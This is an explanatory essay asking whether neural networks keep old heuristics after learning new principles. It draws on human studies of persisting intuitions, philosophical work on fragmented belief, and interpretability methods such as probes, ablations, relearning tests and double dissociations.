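# Do trained models keep old intuitions in separate stores when they learn new rules?

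## Where does the question come from, and what exactly does it ask?

People who learn a scientific principle often keep the everyday intuition that it contradicts. Adults who know that the Earth goes round the sun take longer to agree with that statement than to agree that the moon goes round the Earth, and they get it wrong more often. Psychologists call the earlier ideas an intuitive or naive theory, and they disagree about what happens to it when a student learns the scientific theory.

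The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and other language models. A network also learns some things before others, and what it learns first is often a *heuristic*, a shortcut or everyday assumption that gives the right answer only in some cases. Later training may teach it a *principle*, a more general rule that contradicts the heuristic in at least some cases. The heuristic may then be gone, or it may remain in the network and occasionally produce the answer. It can be hard to tell which has happened, because a network that has lost its heuristic can give the same answers as one that still has it but isn't using it.

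### A test of speed

Nobody can observe an old belief directly, so Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel, of Occidental College in Los Angeles, looked for interference from it. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012) they reported an experiment with 150 students, who judged 200 short statements true or false as fast as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, among them astronomy, fractions, germs and mechanics, with five concepts in each subject and four statements for each concept. The four statements share a sentence frame. On two of them everyday intuition and science give the same verdict, and on the other two they clash. An earlier run with 65 students, which Shtulman and Valcarcel described in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), included these items:

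| Verdict of intuition | Verdict of science | About motion | About matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | A moving bullet loses speed | Rocks are composed of matter |
| false | false | A moving bullet loses weight | Numbers are composed of matter |
| true | false | A moving bullet loses force | Fire is composed of matter |
| false | true | A moving bullet loses height | Air is composed of matter |

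The idea that a bullet "loses force" reflects how many people picture motion. They think a moving object carries a supply of force, which the gun or thrower put into it and which gradually runs out. Psychologists call this the impetus theory of motion. In Newton's mechanics, a force acts on the bullet from outside, so the bullet has no supply of force to lose.

If the old theory survived learning the science, it should interfere with the clashing statements, making people slower and less accurate on them than on the others. If learning had erased it, the clashing statements should be no harder. The students were slower and less accurate on the clashing statements, taking almost half a second longer on average, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across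 the Lifespan* that 86 per cent of the 50 concepts showed a conflict, and that virtually all the students showed it.

In the 65-student run, accuracy fell from 90 to 61 per cent on matter and from 78 to 50 per cent on mechanics, and 50 per cent is chance level on true-or-false questions. Some of those students had probably never learned the mechanics, so their errors can't show that an old theory survives the learning of a new one. The response times for correct answers are better evidence. The lag remained there in nine of the ten subjects, although in mechanics even the correct answers must include many guesses. Shtulman and Valcarcel also report a longer lag in subjects that students master late than in those they master as children (507 against 375 milliseconds). But the times they list for each subject give only about 300 milliseconds for the late group, so that comparison is weak evidence.

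A lag in undergraduates might only mean that they learned the science recently. Shtulman and Harrington therefore gave 200 such statements to 104 younger adults, with an average age of 19.6, and 48 older adults, with an average age of 65.1. The two groups were about equally accurate. The younger adults were 0.36 seconds slower on statements that clash with intuition than on intuitive ones, and the older adults were 0.69 seconds slower. Older people answered everything more slowly, which accounts for some of this difference, but their lag was also proportionally larger, at about 16 per cent of the time they needed for the intuitive statements, compared with about 10 per cent for the younger group. Fractions contributed a good deal (the older adults were 2.11 seconds slower there), and the difference between the age groups was statistically reliable in only four of the ten subjects. Still,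 the lag was clearly no smaller in the older adults, who had known the science for about four decades longer.

Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than anyone else but still showed a lag of 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds for the other older adults. Shtulman and Harrington found no reliable difference between those lags, but with only ten professors, they could easily have missed a real one. Expertise may well shrink the lag without eliminating it.

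### What context and teaching change

If the lag comes from competition between two answers, what else a person is thinking about should affect it. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tested this with 100 students and 480 statements about life and matter. A typical pair is "bricks have weight", where intuition agrees with science, and "bubbles have weight", where it doesn't. Between statements, each student saw an image for two seconds. One group saw textbook material such as force diagrams, another saw everyday photographs such as people with dumbbells, and a third saw a plain cross.

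The scientific images helped a little, raising the odds of a correct answer to about one and a half times those of the other groups. They did not make anyone faster. Across the experiment, correct answers took 1,064 milliseconds for the clashing statements and 940 for the intuitive ones. The everyday photographs did not reduce accuracy compared with the plain cross, which fits the idea that people start with the intuitive reading anyway. This last finding is tentative, because in an earlier analysis by Shtulman and Meller, *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, accuracy rose step by step from the photographs to the cross to the diagrams.

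In a further experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter halfway through the task. The tutorial explained the science and addressed common misconceptions, such as the idea that anything invisible is not matter. The gap in accuracy between intuitive and clashing statements shrank from 10 points to 4 in the subject they had just studied, but did not shrink in the other subject. The gap in speed narrowed by 37 milliseconds overall, but by no more in the taught subject than in the untaught one, so this change came from practice with the task rather than from the tutorial.

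Shtulman and Young set out in advance how they would interpret changes in accuracy and speed. If a diagram or lesson let people bypass the intuitive reading altogether, they would become faster as well as more accurate, because they would have no intuitive reading to suppress. Accuracy would rise but the delay would remain if both readings still came to mind and the lesson only helped people choose the scientific one. They found the second pattern and concluded that people who learn science add a new representation alongside the old one and must then learn which to prefer.

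### Replaced, kept, or never a theory at all

For a long time, most researchers assumed that learning a new theory erases the old one. Carey, in *Cognitive science and science education*, which long predates these experiments, describes the goal of science education as giving students new schemata (organised frameworks of ideas) to replace the ideas they already have. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, compare this view to remodelling a house, which erases the footprint of the original layout. On this view, learning takes the old concepts apart to make the new ones, so the old theory no longer exists, even unused. For example, a child who thinks "alive" means "moves by itself" ends up with a concept of life built on metabolism and no longer has the earlier concept.

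Evidence from patients with Alzheimer's disease is hard to reconcile with this view. Young and Shtulman recount that these patients define life by motion and classify moving things as alive, much as preschoolers do, even when they have plenty of time to answer. If the patients had long ago rebuilt the old concept into the new one, we would expect the disease to leave a damaged version of the new concept, but it seems to leave a working copy of the old one. Another possibility is that the patients formed the old idea again, rather than storing it for sixty years, since moving things still look alive to everyone. Shtulman and Harrington point out that daily life keeps reinforcing intuitive theories, because the sun looks as if it crosses the sky and people speak of sunrises and warm coats.

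The coexistence view is a fairly direct reading of the lag and the evidence from patients. It holds that the old theory remains alongside the new one and competes with it. *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching* (Potvin, 2017) defends this view using response times and brain imaging. Of the several versions, Shtulman and Valcarcel favour one by the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson. In his version, a person notices that two theories fit the same phenomena, such as impetus and Newtonian mechanics for moving objects, and gradually comes to explain those phenomena with whichever theory proves more useful. The other theory remains but has less and less influence.

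Brain imaging gives limited support to the case for competition. People who answer counterintuitive questions correctly show more activity in the anterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, regions that neuroscientists link to noticing errors and holding back responses. This activity is a sign of conflict, but it doesn't show where, if anywhere, the brain stores the old theory. The conflict also needs more careful measurement. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning*, earlier researchers may have failed to clarify the role of inhibition partly because they grouped statements that science accepts and intuition rejects with statements that intuition accepts and science rejects.

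Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, argues that beginners have many small, loosely connected expectations drawn from experience, rather than a theory that science must replace. They expect, for example, that more effort gives more result, or that motion dies away. In this account, called knowledge in pieces, the situation determines which expectations come to mind, and learning physics consists largely of connecting and ordering them.

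Shtulman and Harrington have two replies. In nearly every subject, the lag appeared for at least four of the five concepts, which suggests to them that the concepts are connected. It also appeared in scientists, whose beliefs about nature are hardly fragmented. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) likewise hold that naive physics is a fairly coherent framework, and that the fragments appear later, while students are slowly absorbing the science. But the statements in these experiments came from earlier research on misconceptions, so most concepts could be expected to contain one. A physicist could also hold Newton's mechanics as a single coherent theory and still keep a few unconnected expectations. The lag measures conflict over one statement at a time and doesn't show how the surviving ideas are connected. A network, too, might retain dozens of unrelated shortcuts without retaining anything like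 an old theory.

### Are the slow answers only a matter of unfamiliarity?

A sceptic can accept every measurement so far and still deny that the old intuitions survive. Perhaps people learn counterintuitive facts less well. People rarely discuss the weight of air, for example, and a fact learned once and rarely used will take longer to retrieve. Scientific American raises this objection in its account of the 2012 experiment.

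"Rocks are composed of matter" and "air is composed of matter" have the same predicate, grammar and length. This rules out one explanation for the extra time, that the sentence itself is harder. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy, Potvin and colleagues, 2021) matched its items even more closely. It used 128 statements paired by scientific concept, averaging 8.8 words for those that agree with intuition and 8.9 for those that clash with it.

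Statements matched by predicate and length can still have different subjects, however, and "coral is alive" is surely a less familiar thought than "fish are alive". People also take longer to reject false statements like "the sun is alive", which consists of very common words, than ones like "rocks are alive". Shtulman and Harrington measured a lag of 0.40 seconds on false statements, against 0.55 on true ones. Something pulls people towards answering "true" about the sun, and it is hard to see how a lack of practice would do that.

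Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, tested this directly with 134 students. To measure how familiar each statement's combination of subject and predicate is, they counted how often the two occur together in a large database of published documents. Separately, they had students rate how well each subject fits the intuitive theory, based on whether it moves by itself, has goals and senses its surroundings (for life), or whether one can see, feel and lift it (for matter). The ratings explained 35 per cent of the variation in accuracy across statements, and the counts explained 10 per cent. The ratings explained 26 per cent of the variation in speed, and the counts explained 5 per cent. Each measure explained nearly as much when the other was held constant.

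So familiarity matters, but fit with the old theory seems to matter more. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, as Shtulman and Legare acknowledge. The ratings came from the same students who judged the statements, whereas the word counts came from documents published by many people at different times. A better measure of familiarity might close some of the gap.

Two further arguments against the sceptic differ a good deal in quality. According to Bonar, in *science fact or fiction*, the students of 2012 who knew most about a subject took longer over its clashing statements than students who knew less, which is the opposite of what weak learning predicts. It is a neat result, but Shtulman and Legare found the reverse tendency: students with more science courses behind them were slightly faster on clashing statements. The better argument is about experts. Biology professors at Yale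 were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals, and it would be odd to say that a biology professor has only a weak grasp of the fact that plants are alive. (Shtulman and Young add the fair caution that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about the status of plants any more often than the rest of us.)

On balance, the human evidence makes it likely that some of the old intuition survives. The evidence for two separate stores in the mind is much weaker, because almost any arrangement that produces two answers could cause a half-second lag.

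### What a neural network is made of

Researchers studying people have to infer nearly everything from the speed and accuracy of their answers. They can learn little from a neural network's speed, because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every word it produces. But they can read every number inside the network, change any of them, and see what happens to the answers.

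A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. A large language model has billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while it answers questions. The calculation passes through a series of *layers*. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies some simple further operations and passes new lists to the next layer. These lists are the network's *internal activity*, and they differ for every input. Knowledge can therefore appear both in the weights, where it lasts, and in the activity, where it is present only while the network processes a particular question.

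A language model works on text cut into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its task is *next-token prediction*, in which the last layer assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Training adjusts the weights so that these predictions improve. The measure of error is the *loss*, which for a single token is

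L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a training text reads "with no friction and no push, the puck keeps moving", and the model gives "moving" a probability of 0.20 at that point. The loss is then 1.61. If the probability rises to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. A *gradient step* is one small adjustment in that direction. The training program calculates, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w grew a little, and then moves w the opposite way:

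w → w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the loss over many tokens before each step and often uses a refinement of this formula, but the idea is the same.

*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a model takes a huge number of these steps on a large and varied collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then continues training the same weights, with the same kind of step, on a narrower set of data, for example to make the model answer questions politely or to teach it medical terms.

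The formula depends only on the loss on the current training data, with no term that protects or deletes what the model learned before. Training may remove the push-and-stop heuristic if changing its weights is the quickest way to lower the loss on physics text. It may also leave those weights much as they were, if the loss falls just as well when a later part of the calculation overrides the heuristic. The mathematics of a gradient step allows both outcomes, so people have to find out by experiment which one occurs. The data also matter, because pretraining text contains physics textbooks alongside novels, cartoons and talk of warm coats, and so a language model, like a person, keeps encountering cases where the heuristic works well.

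### Three claims in one question

Asking whether networks keep old intuitions in separate stores raises several questions, and an experiment that supports a yes to one may have no bearing on the others. One such intuition is that a moving object needs a continuing push. This works well for a shopping trolley, which stops soon after one stops pushing. Under Newton's principle, an object keeps its speed and direction unless a net force acts on it, and the trolley stops because of friction. The two rules give the same prediction for the trolley but different predictions for a puck on frictionless ice. Even physicists seem to keep some of the old intuition. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes a study in which expert physicists recalled where a moving object had been and typically placed it further along, on a path that fits impetus physics better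 than Newton's.

Now suppose that a network learned the push rule early and Newton's principle later.

*Retention* is the claim that the old knowledge is still present in the model, whether or not it shows in the output. For example, a network might now answer every question about pucks correctly, however it is worded, while its middle layers still work out the push rule's answer ("it stops") and later layers discard it. The same weights might also carry both rules, so that nobody could remove the push rule without damaging Newton's principle. The old rule would then have survived, but it would have no store of its own, and no change of context would bring it back. Researchers call this *suppression*: the old knowledge stays in the model but no longer determines the output. The opposite is *overwriting*, where learning the new rule destroys the information that carried the old one. The lag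 in human answers is mainly evidence about retention.

*Separateness* is the claim that each body of knowledge has its own store, a part of the model that carries it and that one can remove or change without changing its rival. At any given moment, separateness requires retention, because the model must hold both bodies of knowledge to store them separately. But separate stores don't guarantee that the model will retain both over time. If the push rule sat in one group of weights and Newton's principle in another, later training on an unrelated subject might wipe out the push rule and, because the two were separate, leave Newton's principle intact. Separateness also doesn't imply switching, since the model could use Newton's principle to answer every question and never use the push rule. Among the human findings, the Alzheimer's patients come closest to evidence for separate stores, since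 they lose the scientific idea of life and keep the intuitive one. However, they may only have lost the ability to hold back the intuitive answer, which would produce the same mistakes.

*Context gating* is the claim that features of the input decide which of two bodies of knowledge produces the answer. People do something similar. According to Shtulman and Young's summary of earlier work, a medical setting leads people to think of death as the end of bodily functions, while a religious setting leads the same people to think of it as a spiritual transformation. But psychologists know very little about which circumstances make a person apply an intuitive theory or a scientific one, according to *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*.

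A network could show gating even if it kept none of its old intuitions. Suppose that physics training erased the push rule, and that the network was then trained on cartoon scripts in which everything halts the moment the pushing stops. It might complete an exam question with "keeps moving" and a cartoon scene with "stops". The wording would select the answer, but the network would have learned "stops" from the scripts, after the physics training. Both answers could also depend on the same weights, with the wording changing only the activity that passes through them, in which case there would be no separate stores either.

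A network can appear to be gating two rules when it is using only one. If it predicts that the trolley will stop and the puck will carry on, it may be applying Newton's principle both times, with friction in one case and without it in the other. To detect the push rule, an experimenter has to choose a physical situation where the two rules disagree, keep it fixed, and change only the setting or the wording around it.

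## What are the possible answers, and what evidence would tell them apart?

Suppose a network learned the push rule early and Newton's principle later. It now answers "keeps moving" for the puck on frictionless ice, where the push rule alone would give "stops". At least five arrangements inside the network could produce that answer, and they differ in what has happened to the push rule.

### Five arrangements behind one answer

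The simplest is *overwriting*, which leaves only the principle to contribute:

output = new.

Such a network may still get some pucks wrong, but its mistakes should be no more likely to follow the old push rule than those of a network that never learned it.

Under *suppression*, the network's representation of the puck stays as it was, and training changes only the readout. With h for the representation and R for the readout,

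output before = R_old(h), output after = R_new(h),

and h is the same in both. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, produced something close to this. They trained networks on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for far longer they could still interpret those rules in a text and predict what came next.

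*Context-gated separate stores* are the most demanding arrangement, because retention, separateness and context gating must all hold at once. The context c decides how much each store contributes:

output = g(c) × old + (1 − g(c)) × new.

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1. If exam wording sets it to 0 and cartoon wording sets it to 1, the network uses only Newton's principle in exams and only the push rule in cartoons.

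*Competition* has no gate. Both bodies of knowledge add to every answer, and the larger contribution wins:

output = old + new.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what happens when a false statement in the prompt contradicts a fact that a model learned in training. They measured the scores of the two answers inside the model and altered its *attention*, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They found traces of both mechanisms and could strengthen or weaken some of them. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that the attention heads, the small units that carry out attention, were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These experiments show that two conflicting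 answers can compete inside a model, but they don't show that a model retains an old heuristic after learning a new principle, because one of the answers came from the prompt.

It is also possible that the network never learned Newton's principle. It may have a *patchwork* of narrow shortcuts, such as "pucks on ice keep moving", "spacecraft keep moving" and "trolleys stop", each of which contributes only on the inputs x that it fits:

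output = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x).

This resembles diSessa's "knowledge in pieces." The network would do well on pucks but fail on a bead sliding along a frictionless wire, because none of its shortcuts covers beads. An experimenter might mistake that failure for the return of an old intuition, even though the network had never learned a general rule.

### Fragmented belief

The gated account has a precursor in philosophy, the theory of fragmented belief, which began as an answer to a puzzle about logic. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two contradictory beliefs would seem to be committed to believing everything. Some logicians wanted to block this by changing the rules of inference. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis thought instead that people avoid the problem by holding the beliefs in separate fragments, which guide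 them in different situations, and by drawing conclusions within a fragment but not across two. His example was his own beliefs about the town of Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, but he had never put the three together. When he noticed the conflict, he decided that both ran from north-east to south-west.

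Andy Egan extended the idea to cases where a person has some information but can't always use it. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), he rejected the usual idealisation that one consistent body of beliefs guides everything a person does. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, gives the example of Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "yes, of course" when someone asks whether the name was Gretl. In another example, a man loses power during a film and goes upstairs to check his email on the computer, although he knows that the computer needs electricity. A single set of beliefs can't explain both what these people do and what they evidently know. Egan suggests describing a person by a set of belief states, each paired with the type of context in which it guides behaviour. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*,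 do something similar for decision theory, describing one mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to its own condition of choice.

These pairs play the same role as the gate g(c), but the theory does not require separate stores. Lewis left open whether people store the fragments separately or only use them separately. His fragments also overlapped, since both included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, adds that storing beliefs in different parts of the brain would not by itself make them fragmented, because the division must also show in the person's behavior. A network could therefore fully satisfy the philosophers' theory while storing both rules in the same weights.

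Egan points out two difficulties that also apply to networks. First, a skilled chess player may give terrible advice on chess while playing a brilliant game, so the context has to include the task as well as the surroundings. Second, the theory becomes trivial if it divides contexts too finely. An experimenter who may choose a new value of g for every prompt can fit any set of answers. To make the gated account testable, the experimenter has to state in advance which features of a prompt open the gate and check the prediction on new prompts.

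### One answer, four explanations

A language model's last layer gives each possible next token a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that the old rule adds 2 to the score of "stops", the new rule adds 3 to the score of "keeps moving", and no other answer matters. Then

p(keeps moving) = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73.

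The old answer, "stops", still has a probability of 27 per cent. If the program drew answers at random according to their probabilities, "stops" would come up about once in four tries. A test that records only the top answer gives "keeps moving" every time, so a researcher who relies on it will wrongly report that the old answer is gone.

Recording probabilities is better, but 73 per cent is not evidence of competition either, because a network that has overwritten the push rule would give the same figure if the principle added only 1 to "keeps moving" and nothing added to "stops". The table below gives the probability of "keeps moving" for four networks that all start at 73 per cent on an exam question. The new rule is worth 3 in the competition network and 1 in the overwriting, suppression and gated networks. The old rule is worth 2 wherever it contributes.

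| Account | Exam question | Same puck in a cartoon | Exam question, new contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Suppression | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Gated stores | 73% | 12% | 50% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 12% |

Changing the context exposes the gated network, because the cartoon opens the gate to the old rule. Removing the new contribution exposes the competing network, where the old rule was active all along and now wins. In the gated network this removal does not release the old rule, because the exam wording still holds the gate shut, and the two answers simply tie at 50 per cent. (In a real model, some third answer would probably take over.)

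Overwriting and suppression give the same figures in every column, so the experimenter has to restore the old readout to tell them apart. If the new contribution is still missing, the suppressed network then answers "stops" with 88 per cent probability, while the overwritten network has no old rule left to read out. Suppression can also work by cancellation, where the later layers subtract the old rule's contribution instead of ignoring it. In that case, removing what training added brings the old answer straight back, as in competition.

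The table has no row for the patchwork of shortcuts because its figures depend on which shortcut the experimenter removes. Removing the shortcut for pucks should not change the network's answers about spacecraft, whereas damaging a single general principle should affect its answers about both.

The distinction between competition and gating will also be less clear in real networks. If cartoon wording doubled the old rule's contribution from 2 to 4, "keeps moving" would fall to 27 per cent, and the top answer would change even though both rules were still contributing. A change in the top answer between contexts shows that context matters, but to show that a gate has shut out one rule, the experimenter must also find that the losing rule contributes nothing.

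### Changing the prompt

In the easiest test, the experimenter describes the puck in an exam question, a cartoon scene and perhaps a remark over dinner, and records the probability the model gives each answer. The test also needs control items such as the trolley, because cartoon wording might raise the probability of "stops" for everything, including objects that Newton's principle predicts will eventually stop.

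If the old answer comes back in some settings but not others, that is direct evidence of context gating in the model's behaviour. It is also evidence of retention, provided the model didn't pick up the old answer in later training. However, language models are trained to predict text, and events in cartoons often break the laws of physics. A model that completes a cartoon with "stops" may be using the push rule, or it may have learned both Newton's mechanics and what happens in cartoons. Failing to bring back the old answer proves even less, because another wording might succeed.

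In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on generated documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, instead of the square. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This result is hard to interpret. It looks like a gate that depends on the task, but it could also be competition, with the request for criticism strengthening the older knowledge. The request could also have made the model more inclined to call any claim false, which could be tested by asking it to criticise a text that states the true law.

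### Reading the model's internal activity

A linear probe examines the model's internal activity instead of its output. The experimenter runs many questions through the model, saves the activity of one layer, and labels each question with the answer the push rule would give. The experimenter then trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activity and tests it on questions it has not seen. High accuracy means that someone could work out the old answer from that layer, even if the model always gives the new one.

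But the classifier may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of an early language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they assigned every word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not contain these random labels, so a probe could do well only by memorising them.

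The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The larger probe's success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise nearly everything it was given. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

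Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

Accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one. A low selectivity therefore doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task entirely by itself.

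The push rule raises a further problem that no control task solves. A network that uses Newton's principle must also encode whether anything is pushing the puck, because a push is one of the forces on it. A probe can easily turn "nobody is pushing" into "the push rule's answer is *stops*", so it would succeed even on a network that had never learned the push rule. The fairest comparison is therefore with a network that learned Newton's principle from the beginning. If the probe does no better on the network that once used the push rule, it has found the information the rule uses rather than the rule itself.

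Even a clear result from a probe shows only that the model has retained the information. It doesn't show that the model uses the information or keeps it in a separate store.

### Intervening on activity and weights

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and checking whether the answers change. They commonly take the direction in the model's activity that a probe relies on, set the activity along that direction to zero, and run the rest of the calculation. A large drop in accuracy is supposed to show that the model needed the information, and no drop is supposed to show that it didn't.

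*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. Suppose the activity holds the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second copy without loss. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though y is still there in both cases.

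Jiang found both patterns in networks trained on simple tasks such as counting how deeply brackets nest. In one network, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy on brackets by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In another, a pretrained model that determined whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.02 per cent, which seems to show that the model did not use the information.

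Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could find the information. The second model lost almost all its accuracy. As a control, Jiang deleted equally large sets of random directions. Across the tests on two pretrained models, the models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy after the full deletion, and less than 3 per cent after the random deletions. A researcher who deleted a single direction for the push rule and saw no change could therefore easily be wrong to call it unused. The stricter method is better but removes only what a linear probe can read, so information in a more complicated form might survive.

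Experimenters can also add or swap activity instead of deleting it. If they write the pattern for "stops" into a middle layer and the answer changes, they have shown that the pattern is enough to change the answer, but not that the model normally reaches its answer this way. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that such a change can act through a normally dormant pathway. The old answer might then come from the intervention rather than from anything the network retained.

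Interventions on weights have a similar difficulty. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes networks with an added memory, in which blocks hold the content and a routing mechanism selects among them. Wiping either the blocks or the routing reduced recall of single facts to close to zero. Someone who wiped only the routing might have concluded that the facts were stored there, when the network simply could no longer access them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that a component with a strong causal effect may be one important step in a distributed process. For the same reason, a researcher who disables a gate may wrongly conclude that the old rule itself is gone.

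### Teaching the old rule again

If a network has kept something of the push rule, it should learn the rule faster the second time. The experimenter fine-tunes it on a few examples of the rule and counts the training steps until it answers "stops" on new examples. The experimenter does the same with a control network that has the same design and the same training in Newton's mechanics but has never learned the push rule. If the first network needed 40 steps and the control 400, that would be good evidence that the first network had kept something of the rule.

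Without the control, relearning the push rule in 40 steps would not show that the rule survived. Heuristics are usually simple, which is why networks learn them early, and any competent network might pick one up in 40 steps. Even with the control, the first network's advantage could come from a more general skill. It may have learned to pay attention to pushes, or to read the relevant kind of story better, and either would help it relearn the push rule whether or not the rule survived. We could check this by training a third network on a different rule about pushes, of about the same difficulty, before teaching it Newton's mechanics. If it also learned the push rule in 40 steps, the first network's advantage would not depend on having learned that particular rule before.

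Slow relearning doesn't prove overwriting either. A strong new rule could keep an intact old rule from affecting the output, and retraining would then have to weaken the new rule before the old answer could appear. Fast relearning fits suppression, gating and competition equally well, because some of the old rule remains in each case. The test is therefore evidence only about whether the old rule was retained.

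### Why separateness needs a double dissociation

None of these tests shows that the two rules have separate stores. For that, the experimenter has to remove part A and find that the push rule fails while Newton's principle survives, then remove part B and find the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this a *double dissociation*, and have long used it to infer separate systems in the mind from patients with different injuries. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two famous patients, KT and WB. KT could read aloud all regular words and made-up words, but only 47 per cent of words with irregular spelling. WB could read 90 per cent of real words, but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have one system for pronunciation rules and another for whole words.

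A single removal that harms one ability more than another is not enough to show that the two use separate stores, because one may simply be more fragile. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, networks that lost a quarter of the weights holding the facts still recalled 99.7 per cent of single facts, but their accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell from 81 to 52 per cent. With half the weights gone, the figures were 79 and 2 per cent. Combining facts was hit harder because it needs the same stored facts in better condition, not because it has its own store. No amount of damage to the facts would produce the opposite pattern, in which networks lose single facts but can still combine them.

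Two removals with opposite effects rule out the simplest version of this explanation, but not every version. If two tasks use one shared resource in different ways, light damage may hurt one task more, and heavy damage may hurt the other more. Bullinaria calls such patterns resource artefacts. The best way to guard against them is to vary the amount of damage and require that the spared ability stay close to normal while the other collapses.

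Chater objects in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks could share their entire mechanism apart from one tiny component each, and damage to those components would still produce a perfect double dissociation. For example, some people are allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and others have the reverse problem, but this doesn't show that people digest the two foods in separate systems. Similarly, the push rule and Newton's principle might use the same parts of a network to understand the scene and differ only in a few weights near the end. Each rule would then have a small store of its own in the sense used here, since one could remove either without changing the other, but the network would not contain two complete theories. Any claim that the rules are separate should therefore include an estimate of how much they share.

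Artificial networks have produced double dissociations without separate modules. The best-known case is in Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, Plaut trained a network to get from the spelling of words to their meaning. Concrete and abstract words both used the network's *feed-forward* connections, which pass activity on, and its *recurrent* connections, which feed activity back into the network. But concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. As a result, damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more.

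Bullinaria disputes how widely this example applies. In simulations, he and Chater found that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations, provided the network is not so small that chance effects distort the results. He thinks his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. But he also reports that general damage to a single network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. A double dissociation between an old heuristic and a new principle therefore might not be evidence of separate stores, because the network may have seen far more examples of one than of the other.

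Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that shows them, and attributes them to the tails of an ordinary bell curve. If a researcher damages a network in a thousand random ways and picks the two most striking results, those two may well show opposite patterns of impairment. It is much safer to choose parts A and B using one set of questions, test the effect of removing them on another set, and compare the results with random removals of the same size.

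A recent experiment comes close to this standard, though on a different pair of abilities. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes prompts in which an object's colour decides who gets it: blue or green goes to Anna, red or brown to Ben. The experimenters searched the activity of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a part they could swap to change the colour it reported. Swapping the part they found changed the reported colour every time and never changed who got the object. Swapping another part changed who got the object every time, but also changed the reported colour in 32 per cent of cases. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3, where the first swap also changed who got the object in 49 per cent of cases and the second also changed the reported colour in 29 per cent. So even the better result is closer to one clean dissociation and one partial one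 than to two clean ones. The results also concern activity during a single prompt, not what the weights store.

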